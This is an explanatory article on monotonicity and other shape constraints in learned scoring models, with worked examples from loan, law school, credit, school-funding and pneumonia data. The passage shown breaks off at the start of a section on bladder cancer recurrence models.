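# Monotonicity and other shape constraints as safeguards in learned models: why they are imposed, how often models break them, and what they cost

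## What a shape constraint is and how a trained model breaks one

A shape constraint is a rule, set by a model's builder before training, that limits how the model's output may change as an input changes. The most common one, the monotonicity constraint, lets the output move in only one direction when a chosen input rises and all other inputs stay fixed. For example, a higher grade may never lower an admission score, and a larger debt may never lower an estimated risk of default. Lenders, hospitals and universities use models to score cases from tables of data, in which each row is a case and each column is an input, or "feature". Training searches for the function that best reproduces the known outcomes of past cases. It does not favour functions that respond to grades or debts in the direction people expect, so a builder who needs that direction has to impose it.

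The idea is older than machine learning. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) recounts that Barlow and colleagues set out the statistics of order restrictions in 1972, that Archer and Wang built these restrictions into neural networks in 1993, and that they are now increasingly standard in credit scoring.

### The definition

Write z for the input of interest and x for all the others. In the form that Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, use, a model f satisfies an increasing monotonicity constraint in z if

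f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

If f is differentiable in z, this is the same as requiring ∂f/∂z ≥ 0 everywhere. If the output must never rise as z increases, the requirement is ∂f/∂z ≤ 0. Both allow a derivative of zero, so a model that ignores z satisfies either constraint.

The rule must hold for every combination of inputs, including those that no past case had, so a single pair of inputs is enough to show that a model breaks it. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "counterexample pair" for two inputs that differ only in the constrained feature and whose outputs are in the wrong order. When a model has several constrained features, a tester can check them one at a time, because an increase in several features at once can be split into steps that each change one feature.

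"All other inputs fixed" means that the rule compares an applicant only with an otherwise identical applicant. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, also define a strong version without that clause, where a higher income must never lead to a smaller loan, whatever else differs. Taken literally, the strong version is close to useless for scoring. Two applicants with equal incomes would have to get equal loans, since neither may rank below the other, so the model could use only income. Researchers nearly always mean the weaker version.

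The weaker version guarantees less than it may seem to, because real inputs change together. Someone who changes jobs for a higher salary also resets their years with the current employer, so a constraint on salary alone does not ensure that their score improves.

### Wrong signs and misleading averages

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so raising one input by δ always changes the output by the coefficient times δ. The output therefore can't dip locally, but a coefficient can have the wrong sign. The model is then monotone in the wrong direction, and every pair of cases that differs only in that input is a counterexample. Logistic regression turns a linear sum into a probability, and a two-class logistic regression can break the order only through a wrong sign. This matters when interpreting counts of violations, because Sharma and Wehrheim's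 tests on ninety models found violations in logistic regressions on eight of ten datasets. If a builder imposes the constraint on a linear model with one wrong sign, training will normally set that coefficient to zero, which preserves the order but means the model no longer uses the input.

A constraint that holds for every individual may not hold for group averages. Suppose an admissions score must never fall as an applicant's poverty level rises. Wang and Gupta construct a case in which a model obeys this rule for every student, but the less poor of two neighbouring groups still scores 1.2 points higher on average. This happens because one kind of student scores 1.5 at both poverty levels but makes up 90% of the less poor group and only 10% of the poorer one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the overall averages because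 the groups have different make-ups.

The constraint does limit the gap. Wang and Gupta prove that if scores are never negative, the less poor group's average is at most C times the poorer group's, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares of any one kind of applicant. They first give each less poor applicant the score of an otherwise identical poorer one, which cannot lower the average. They then reweight to the poorer group's mix of applicants, which multiplies the average by at most C. In the example C is 9, so the limit is loose.

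Good averages don't protect individuals either. Wang and Gupta imagine a selector for a sports team, where men and women have the same distribution of heights. The selector accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Half of each sex gets in, so the average acceptance rates match, but a man and a woman of the same height always get opposite results.

### Five loans and a faulty tree

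A trained model can violate monotonicity even when its training data are perfectly monotone. Sharma and Wehrheim show this with five past loan decisions. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, and the possible loans, in increasing order, are "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

| Row | Contract length | Loan | Income | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 25.0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | no | 17.8 | 3 |
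| C | 11 | medium | 39.0 | 0 |
| D | 15 | medium | 25.5 | 2 |
| E | 20 | high | 100.0 | 1 |

The rows are sorted by contract length, and the loans in that order are no, no, medium, medium, high. Sorting by income gives the same sequence. Only the number of children is in no particular order.

Sharma and Wehrheim then give a decision tree that training on these rows could produce. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and has a fixed output for each final branch, or leaf. This tree has four leaves and does not use the number of children.

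| Contract length | Income | Tree's output | Training rows that land here |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 | under 30 | no | A, B |
| under 10 | 30 or more | high | none |
| 10 or more | under 50 | medium | C, D |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | high | E |

The tree classifies all five rows correctly. But for an applicant with an income of 30 and no children, lengthening the contract from 9 to 10 lowers the output from "high" to "medium", with nothing else changed. The same drop occurs at every income from 30 up to 50. At other incomes, a longer contract never lowers the output. Below 30 it raises the output from "no" to "medium", and from 50 upwards the output stays at "high". A higher income never lowers the output.

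The fault is in the second leaf, which no training row reaches, so its label has no effect on the fit. Relabelling it "medium", "low" or "no" would make the order hold everywhere, in both contract length and income, with all five rows still right. The tree has the only other possible label, which breaks the order. The table could not have prevented this. Its rows are in order from top to bottom, but no two of them differ only in contract length, so it contains no direct test of the constraint.

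This teaching example is slightly artificial, because the usual tree-growing programs stop splitting once all the rows in a branch have the same outcome. They would have left rows A and B in one leaf and never created the empty one. In real models, the counterpart of the empty leaf is a region with only a few training cases, which determine the output there. The constraint does worsen the fit to the training data in such a region, because it overrules those cases. Whether it also worsens predictions on new cases depends on whether those few cases reflect noise or a real pattern, which can only be determined by measurement.

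### Two kinds of model and two measures

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one learned curve per input: f(x) = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₖ(xₖ). When one input moves and the rest stay fixed, only that input's curve changes the output. The model therefore obeys a monotonicity constraint on that input exactly when the curve never falls, which anyone can check on a plot. *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (Narayan and Zhao) builds each curve from straight segments between fixed points, so the constraint becomes a list of inequalities requiring that no point lie lower than the one before it.

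Even a model this simple goes wrong when nobody imposes the inequalities. Narayan and Zhao trained a GAM to recommend coffee shops by their distance from the user. Its ratings were sensible between 5 and 20 kilometres, where it had plenty of examples. Beyond 20 kilometres it had fewer examples, and it rated shops 30 kilometres away above shops 20 kilometres away. Ordinary smoothing of the curve did not fix this. The constrained version fitted the distances with plenty of examples, and its ratings kept falling beyond them.

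A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The common libraries are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The sum of several hundred trees can capture interactions between inputs that a plain GAM misses, but nobody can tell by reading the trees whether the output will rise or fall when an input rises. The libraries let a user declare a direction for each input, which they then enforce as they build the trees.

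Two measures of model quality matter in what follows, AUC and calibration. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about one in ten borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% will default. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all the probabilities from a well-calibrated model leaves its AUC unchanged but makes its predicted risks half the observed default rates.

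Neither measure is good at detecting a broken order. Test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so a region with few training cases also has few test cases, and a violation there barely changes the score. The loan tree is the extreme case, since it breaks the order and still gets all five answers right.

### Other shapes

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which the output changes, but not how fast it changes. A diminishing-returns constraint requires each further step in an input to change the output less than the one before. For the coffee shops, Narayan and Zhao suggest that each extra kilometre should lower the rating less than the last. Where the output rises with the input, this makes the curve concave, steep at first and then flatter. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) showed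 how to train flexible models that are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

Some inputs have a best value in the middle. A single-peak constraint (unimodality) lets the output rise up to one point but not after it. *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine. The right dose brings a patient's hormone level close to its target, and doses further away in either direction do worse, so a monotonicity constraint on the dose would be a mistake.

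A trust constraint governs how one input changes the effect of another. An average of 4.8 stars means more with 900 reviews than with three, so the output should respond more strongly to the star rating when the number of reviews is high. If f is the output, a the rating and b the number of reviews, one version requires that the slope ∂f/∂a never fall as b rises. *Shape Constraints for Set Functions* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed constraints of this type, with restaurant reviews as the example. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) added others, including a dominance constraint, which requires that one input always matter more than another.

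They also note that a shape constraint describes the function without reference to any data. A model that satisfies a monotonicity constraint will therefore satisfy it for future applicants too. "Income explains more of the variation in scores than age" is not a shape constraint, because it can be true of one population of applicants and false of the next.

### How to secure an order

The simplest approach is to train the model without constraints and check it afterwards. Sivaraman and colleagues translate a trained network into logical formulas and use a solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can all be true together, to search for a counterexample pair. The same search can also correct outputs one at a time. If a house-price model puts a four-room house below a three-room one, their method instead returns the highest price the model gives at any smaller number of rooms. They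 prove that the corrected model is monotone. Every prediction then requires a search, which took a few seconds on standard datasets.

Penalty training adds a penalty to the loss for violations found during training. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and the builder has to choose the penalty's weight. *DIM* (2025), a study of such penalties in neural networks, notes that too small a weight fails to enforce the order, while too large a weight harms the predictions. Tan objects that the remaining violations depend on the input and are hard to audit.

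The third option is a model that is monotone by construction, meaning that its form makes a violation impossible whatever the data. The simplest example is a linear model with no negative coefficients. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) does this for a type of neural network that learns a curve on each connection. Each number that defines a curve equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive, so the numbers stay in increasing order however the network is trained. The guarantee still holds after retraining, whereas a check on a finished model would have to be repeated. The usual worry is that such forms rule out good models as well as those that break the constraint.

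### Why impose one

People impose these constraints for four different reasons, and the reason decides what would count as success.

Some constraints express social norms. Wang and Gupta's examples include speeding fines that increase with how far a driver exceeded the limit, and transplant rules that put sicker patients first. Violating such a constraint wrongs somebody, however well the model predicts. Tan similarly holds that a risk-scoring model that breaks the required order is inadmissible regardless of its accuracy. Wang and Gupta accept that such a constraint may lower measured accuracy when the data are biased, because the test data then have the same bias as the training data.

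If an expert's rule is right, a constraint based on it removes only wrong answers, so it should leave accuracy on new cases unchanged or improve it. Krasnov and colleagues cite the expectation that a higher dose should not lower predicted toxicity. If such a constraint clearly lowers accuracy, the expert's rule may be wrong. Krasnov and colleagues also tested a constrained network on artificial functions that rose with each of four inputs. Its median squared error was 0.01, against 105.12 for the same kind of network without the constraint. Much of that gap probably comes from the instability of the unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much a constraint would help elsewhere.

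A third reason is that the person scored is owed an explanation. Sharma and Wehrheim point out that a monotone model supports statements such as "she gets a larger loan because she has a higher income". Narayan and Zhao add that a builder can promise applicants before training starts that higher grades will never count against them. Without the constraint, such statements can be false. A lender using the five-row tree might tell the applicant with an income of 30 and a contract length of 10 that a longer contract would help, when a shorter one would have brought a larger loan.

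The last reason to impose a constraint is to keep a model's behaviour sound where data are thin. TensorFlow's guide to its library for shape-constrained models warns that flexible models often behave wildly in parts of the input space that the training data do not cover. A built-in constraint still holds there. But a monotonicity constraint fixes only the direction of the response, so the model's predictions there can still be far too high or too low.

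## Law school applicants penalised for higher grades

Much of the ethical case for shape constraints draws on an example that Wang and Gupta published in 2020. Suppose a law school ranks its applicants, or awards its scholarships, by their predicted chance of passing the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass before they can practise. The prediction is based on undergraduate grade point average (GPA), which runs up to 4, and the score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Most people would expect a higher GPA or LSAT score to help an applicant, or at worst to make no difference.

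The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, spent five years following the students who started law school in autumn 1991 and reported the results in *Predictors of Bar Passage* (LSAC, 1998). Wang and Gupta took 19,064 training examples from these records and trained four models of similar size: a two-layer neural network, gradient-boosted trees, and two GAMs, one with monotonicity constraints on both inputs and one without.

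All three unconstrained models (a neural network, boosted trees and a GAM) penalised some students for a better record. At an LSAT score of 15, the neural network rated a GPA of 2.7 above one of 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. The GAM penalised some students for a higher GPA, and its fault is in one way the worst, because a GAM adds up separate curves and so a dip in its GPA curve applies at every LSAT score.

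These are small models from 2020, but the problem is easy to reproduce. TensorFlow's tutorial *Shape Constraints for Ethics with Tensorflow Lattice*, last run in December 2024, trains a new neural network and boosted trees on the same data, and both models violate monotonicity in GPA and LSAT score.

Both of the network's reversals involve extremely low LSAT scores. In the tutorial's training data, the mean score is 36.8, the standard deviation is 5.5 and the lowest score is 11. A score of 15 is therefore about four standard deviations below the mean, and the network may not have been trained on any student who scored 10. Wang and Gupta don't report a violation rate, so it is unclear how many real students the reversals would have affected. But the data cover only students whom law schools had admitted, while an admissions model has to score all applicants, among whom low scores are more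 common.

### Where the reversals come from

Wang and Gupta mostly blame sparse data. The model has only two inputs and about 19,000 training examples, but the students cluster around typical grades and scores, so the model may fit noise elsewhere, where there are few examples. There may also be fewer than 19,064 usable examples, because that figure is 70% of all 27,234 students in the dataset, and LSAC had bar results for only 23,086 students. TensorFlow's tutorial uses 15,980 training examples after dropping incomplete records.

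Clean and plentiful data can also produce a reversal, because universities grade differently. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. Suppose 1,000 law students have a GPA of 2.7, of whom 800 come from that university and pass the bar at a rate of 95%, and 200 come from elsewhere and pass at a rate of 85%. The overall pass rate at 2.7 is then 93%. If students with a 3.0 all come from elsewhere and 90% of them pass, students with a 2.7 really are more likely to pass. A model that ranks a 2.7 higher predicts well on average, but it puts a student from elsewhere with a 3.0 below a weaker classmate with a 2.7. The constraint would make the model somewhat less accurate here, even on new data. A better remedy is to add the university as an input, so that the model can compare students who faced the same grading.

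The admissions process may be another cause. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) gives an average correlation between LSAT score and GPA of −0.05 among enrolled students, but an estimated 0.25 among applicants. Selection weakens the link because students admitted with low LSAT scores often have high grades. Those admitted with both a low score and low grades probably had some other strength that the data don't record. They may therefore do surprisingly well, and a model could learn to treat a lower grade as a good sign. Wang and Gupta don't test this explanation. If it is right, the reversal would be accurate for enrolled students but misleading for applicants, so the constraint's correction would be scored as an error in a test on enrolled students.

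The outcomes can also be biased. In an invented example, Wang and Gupta fit a curve to the scores that past reviewers gave to résumés. The reviewers discriminated against older candidates, so the curve falls for people with many years of experience.

### The argument from norms

Wang and Gupta call their approach deontological, meaning that they judge a model by whether it follows a rule in each case. Most work on fairness in machine learning compares outcomes across groups. Their argument has three premises: society has a norm about how some input may affect a person's score, ordinary training can produce a model that breaks the norm, and a monotonicity constraint expresses the norm. The law school models establish the second premise. How plausible the other two are depends on the norm, and Wang and Gupta propose two norms.

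The first norm, "do not penalise good attributes", applies here only if a high LSAT score and a high GPA are good attributes. As predictors, they mostly are. LSAC found that LSAT scores and law school grades were the strongest predictors of bar passage in every group it studied. Its 2026 summary puts the correlation with first-year law grades, adjusted to describe applicants, at 0.60 for the LSAT and 0.42 for GPA. *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies*, by the legal-education nonprofit AccessLex, provides weaker evidence, with LSAT scores having some predictive relationship to bar results at only 5 of 19 law schools. As the title suggests, this may be partly because the students within one school are similar.

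Whether grades and LSAT scores should decide who gets a place is a separate dispute, and Wang and Gupta acknowledge that using them to allocate opportunities may raise ethical issues. Students of colour in the 1991 class started with lower grades and LSAT scores than white students, but 84.7% of them eventually passed the bar, and LSAC concluded that this justified looking beyond those two measures. Under the constraint, a model can ignore the LSAT or rely on it completely, as long as it doesn't count a higher score against an applicant, so the constraint is compatible with nearly every position in this dispute.

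Under the second norm, "favour the less fortunate", the poorer of two otherwise identical applicants should come first. More people would reject this norm, since it gives one applicant priority over an equally qualified one. The constraint also expresses it less well, because a model that ignores poverty can satisfy the constraint without favouring poorer applicants. A strict version, with > in place of ≥, would require a higher score for the poorer applicant, but a negligible increase would be enough. Neither version determines how far poverty should make up for lower grades, which is the main question in setting an admissions policy.

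Both norms have a problem with omitted inputs, because "otherwise alike" covers only the inputs the model has. Wang and Gupta take the inputs as given but accept that the method is fully effective only if the builder identifies and constrains every relevant one. For example, if a model also uses class rank without a constraint, the effect of rank can cancel what a student gained through grades.

Proxies are harder to deal with, because a model constrained not to penalise poverty can still penalise the neighbourhoods where poor applicants live. Wang and Gupta concede that inputs correlated with a sensitive one can cause indirect discrimination, but reply that statistical measures of fairness have the same problem. But a comparison of admission rates would at least reveal that poor applicants were doing badly, even if it couldn't identify the input responsible. The model would still pass a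 check of the monotonicity constraint on poverty.

One objection to the constraints is that people disagree about norms. Wang and Gupta answer that many reasonable ethical positions conflict, so no single method will be enough. They present the constraints as one tool among several, which doesn't directly apply to inputs without an order, such as addresses, photographs and voice recordings. This modest claim seems right, but it leaves the choice of norm to whoever builds the model.

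### When 95% pass anyway

Wang and Gupta found that enforcing the order did not make predictions much worse on the law school data. If it had, even people who accept the norm might have hesitated to enforce it.

| Model | Constraints | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | none | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| GAM | GPA and LSAT | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | none | 94.97% | 94.89% |
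| Boosted trees | none | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The constrained GAM has the highest test accuracy, but the table provides almost no evidence of how the constraint affects accuracy, because 94.86% of the students in the data passed the bar. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right about as often as the best of these models. The two GAMs differ by 0.08 percentage points, or about four students in a test set of some 5,400. In TensorFlow's tutorial, 125 of the 2,328 students in the validation set failed, and the boosted trees identified four of them.

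*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) makes the general point that a constraint can reduce accuracy by no more than the constrained inputs add, an amount the paper calls the ablation gap. A model can satisfy a monotonicity constraint by ignoring the input, so the best constrained model should do no worse than a model without that input. In the law school case, both inputs are constrained, and a model that ignores both predicts that everyone passes. The constraints could therefore have lowered accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, however badly they distorted the model.

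The log loss, which TensorFlow's tutorial reports, is more informative because it uses the predicted probabilities. It grows when a model gives a low probability to what happened. A model that gave every student the same 94.86% chance of passing would have a log loss of about 0.20. On the test set, the tutorial's unconstrained lattice, a flexible model in which the two inputs can interact, had a log loss of 0.1672, and the constrained one had 0.1654. So grades and LSAT scores help predict who will pass, and in this one run the constraints didn't make the predictions worse.

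Predicting a different outcome, such as passing on the first attempt, would also have helped. The 94.86% counts everyone who eventually passed, including those who needed several attempts, and LSAC notes that initial pass rates were substantially lower. First-time and eventual pass rates still differ. O'Neal's *Bar Exam Results Are In* reports that 84.1% of first-time takers passed in 2025, while about 92% of 2023 graduates had passed within two years.

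### Late payers and poor schools

Wang and Gupta repeated the comparison on 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan, this time to predict who would default. The inputs include how many months behind each user was with payments in each month from April to September 2005. The constraint is that being further behind may never lower the predicted risk. An unconstrained GAM with two inputs, marital status and April's repayment status, gave people five or six months behind a lower predicted risk than people two or three months behind. Only 122 users in the training data were three or more months behind, and the GAM had reproduced their noisy averages.

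With these two inputs, the constraint raised test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60%. With all 24 inputs and six constraints, one for each month, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, the only sizeable loss in the three experiments. Training accuracy barely changed, from 82.44% to 82.35%, so Wang and Gupta attributed the loss to the randomness of the sample.

The test set is a fifth of the data, or 6,000 users, so a fall of 1.16 percentage points means about 70 more errors. If each model had its own random test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. But the description of the experiment suggests a single split of the data, with both models tested on the same users. Most of the chance variation then cancels out, because hard cases are hard for both models, and only the users they classify differently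 affect the gap. If there were 300 such users, the standard error would be √300, or about 17 users, and a net loss of 70 would be four standard errors. A loss of 70 would be within the usual range of chance only if the models disagreed on at least 1,260 or so users, more than a fifth of the test set, which seems unlikely for two versions of the same GAM with nearly equal training accuracy.

So the choice of test users is probably not the explanation. The training accuracy is still a good reason to doubt that the constraints removed a real pattern, since removing one should have worsened the fit to the training data too. An unlucky training run is also possible. Wang and Gupta give one figure per model, and telling these explanations apart would take repeated splits and runs. The discussion of five credit datasets further on includes a later estimate of the accuracy lost on the same Taiwanese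 data.

TensorFlow's tutorial repeats only the two-input version, and the result again barely changes, from 81.68% to 81.72%. Its code stores marital status as a number and also forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as that number rises. The tutorial gives no reason for this second constraint, and it is hard to think of a norm that would justify it.

The third experiment concerns DonorsChoose.org, a website where American teachers ask the public to fund classroom projects. Wang and Gupta predicted which of 619,327 projects the site would class as "exciting", a label that depends partly on whether the project was fully funded. An unconstrained GAM with two inputs, poverty level and number of students reached, scored projects from the second-poorest of four poverty levels below those from the next richer level. It also scored projects that reached more than 100 students below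 those that reached 30 to 100. The constrained GAM did not rank projects in either of these ways.

Only 5.91% of projects were "exciting", so Wang and Gupta measured AUC, which avoids the problem with accuracy in the law school data. Constraining both inputs moved the test AUC from 0.517 to 0.518. Constraining the same two inputs in a 28-input model left it at 0.746. But an AUC of 0.517 is hardly better than random ranking, so poverty level and number of students are very weak predictors of which projects succeed. By the argument about the ablation gap, constraining them probably could have done almost no harm to performance here either. The credit-card data are the better test of how much constraints reduce performance, because payment history matters there. The two-input model was only half a percentage point less accurate than the one with all 24 inputs.

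### From individuals to groups

A monotonicity constraint also limits the gap between group averages. The limit is set by the factor C introduced earlier, which is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares of any one kind of applicant. Suppose a college's model may never give a student from a poorer school a lower chance of admission than an otherwise identical student from a richer one. The only other input is whether the student does many extracurricular activities, which is more common at richer schools.

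| | Richer schools | Poorer schools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students with many activities | 60% | 30% |
| Their chance of admission | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of admission for the others | 20% | 30% |
| Overall admission rate | 56% | 48% |

This is Simpson's paradox again. Students from poorer schools have a better chance in both rows, but more students at richer schools do many activities.

In the first step of Wang and Gupta's proof, students from richer schools are given the same chances as identical students from poorer ones, which raises their rate from 56% to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. The second step accounts for the different mix of students at each type of school. Students with many activities are twice as common at richer schools, and the others are less common there, so C is 2 and the 66% can be at most 2 × 48% = 96%. If both types of school had the same mix, C would be 1, and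 the richer schools could not have the higher rate.

For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta prove a second limit that also accounts for who was accepted. In this example it is 63%, compared with 96% for the first limit. Computing the second limit requires the model's decisions, and anyone who has those can count the admission rates directly. Wang and Gupta also prove a similar limit for the acceptance rates of qualified applicants.

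Extra inputs weaken the guarantee because they divide people into more kinds, some of which may be much more common in one group than in the other. Wang and Gupta's results for school funding fit this. They measured the largest amount by which a less poor group's selection rate exceeded a poorer group's. The constraints cut this gap from 0.70 percentage points to 0.02 with two inputs, but only from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28. Among projects that really were "exciting", the gap fell from 0.71 to 0.04 with two inputs, but only from 0.40 to 0.33 with 28. All the gaps were below one percentage point even without the constraints, so there was little unfairness of this kind to remove.

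Enforcing an order can even widen some gaps between groups. Wang and Gupta prove that replacing a finished model's scores with the closest scores that respect the order can't increase the average gap between neighbouring groups. But that average depends only on the scores of the richest and poorest groups, so individual gaps can still grow. In their counterexample, the largest gap rises from 0.85 to 1.2 points. Tan warns more generally that a monotonicity guarantee "is not a fairness guarantee", because it controls neither calibration nor error rates across groups.

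### Resentment and rival rules

At about the same time, Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, arrived at the same constraint for a different reason, which was to prevent two kinds of resentment. A person has class resentment if they would have received a better score with the same qualifications but, say, a different race or gender. They have score resentment if they would have received a better score with worse qualifications. A model avoids both if it doesn't use the protected attribute and is monotone in every input that has a better and a worse end.

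This rule conflicts with favouring the less fortunate. If poverty counts as a protected attribute, a model that gives poorer applicants a higher score creates class resentment among the other applicants, who would have scored higher if they had been poor. Only a model that ignores poverty satisfies both rules. So people who agree that models should be monotone may still disagree about which inputs to use.

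Cole and Williamson also found that trying to make groups equal can cause reversals, independently of sparse data. In their simulated example, future performance rises with a test score. The majority and the minority have the same average score, but the majority's scores are more spread out, so it has most of the highest scores. A neural network that accepts the best expected performers gives the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A penalty for unequal acceptance rates reduces this ratio to 1.13, but everyone who scores between 0.9 and 4.0 then has a lower chance than someone who scores exactly 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint removes the reversal and gives a ratio of 1.11. The constrained network achieves this by making acceptance less certain for the highest scorers and giving lower scorers some chance.

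The same thing happened with the law school data. Women in the 1991 class tended to have higher grades and lower LSAT scores than men. When Cole and Williamson put a heavy penalty on unequal predictions for men and women, the unconstrained network began to favour lower LSAT scores among students with high grades, so many students could have improved their chances by reporting a lower score.

Cole and Williamson's experiments are also better evidence than the bar exam models of how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity. Their models predicted whether a student's first-year law grades would reach the median. About half the students' grades did, so a model that predicted poorly could be noticeably less accurate. They trained 100 versions of each type of model, with different weights on accuracy and equality, and did the same with data on reoffending and on German loans. For a given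 gap between groups, the monotone network was usually about as accurate as the alternatives or slightly less so.

Later authors treat fairness as an established use of shape constraints. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models, lists correcting violations of social norms among the constraints' applications. In *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) apply monotonicity to the score itself instead of the inputs. They study employers and others who shortlist every candidate whose score is above a threshold. A score can be well calibrated overall while, within one group, people with higher scores are less often qualified than those with lower scores. The shortlist then leaves out the group's better candidates. To prevent this, they require that within every group,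 a higher score go with an equal or higher share of qualified people.

Okati and colleagues used US Census data on about 3.2 million people to test how often a model breaks this rule, with employment as a rough stand-in for being qualified. The model was a logistic regression with its outputs sorted into 15 levels. More than 30% of non-citizens had scores that could expose them to this kind of unfairness, but almost nobody born in the US did. Across the whole population, the risk rose with the number of levels, from below 5% with ten or fewer to above 12% with 40. The researchers repaired the scores by merging neighbouring levels, which made the shortlists only slightly longer.

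A logistic regression has no local dips in any input, so constraints on the inputs would probably not have prevented these failures. But Okati and colleagues' rule depends on who applies, so a model that satisfies it this year may break it next year, whereas a constraint on the function itself holds whoever applies.

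## Medical models that learned that sicker patients are safer

In medicine, people usually rely on knowledge of the disease to decide how a model should order patients by risk. A model can break that order even with plentiful, accurate training data, because doctors treat sicker patients differently and the treatment changes the recorded outcomes. The best-known example dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients.

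One of the methods produced rules that people could read, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought asthmatics probably also benefited from paying more attention to their breathing and seeking help sooner.

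A model with this pattern might have advised hospitals to send asthmatics home, which would have taken away the care that made them low-risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see and change the logistic regression's weight on asthma. The team knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks too, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

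The worry was justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM with a few added interactions on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had spotted in the 1990s. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated the sizes of these effects in pneumonia records from 1989. The odds of death were about 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

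Deleting such inputs does not reliably fix the problem, as Caruana warns. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, for example, so a model trained without the asthma input could probably still learn part of the pattern.

### Editing the curves by hand

Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing the asthma term by either setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for editing a GAM's curves on screen, which a physician and several researchers used on the same pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero and called this a conservative edit, since one could argue that asthmatics should get a higher risk than average. A constraint that asthma may never lower the risk would probably have given the same result, because training on these data would not lead a model to raise the risk.

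They also edited the curve for age. The predicted risk jumped between ages 86 and 87, so they replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87. Past age 100, the predicted risk dropped to roughly that of patients 30 years younger. This might have been noise, since few patients were that old, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients on such weak evidence, so the team gave these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. On a sample of 5,000 patients, accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points, which is equivalent to two patients.

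The drop after 100 was easy to see in a GAM. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) found the same drop in XGBoost and random forest models trained on the pneumonia data, where nobody could have found it by looking at a curve. Builders of such models need a test that uses only the predictions.

### A one-step test on bladder cancer patients

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) developed such a test for models that predict whether bladder cancer will come back, in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. They studied cancers that had not grown into the bladder's muscle, which return in up to 78% of patients within five years. Doctors therefore keep inspecting the bladder with a camera, and a good estimate of the risk would help them decide how often to do so.

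The data came from BOXIT, a randomised trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 British sites between 2007 and 2012. Abbas and colleagues left out patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435 patients, 153 had a recurrence.

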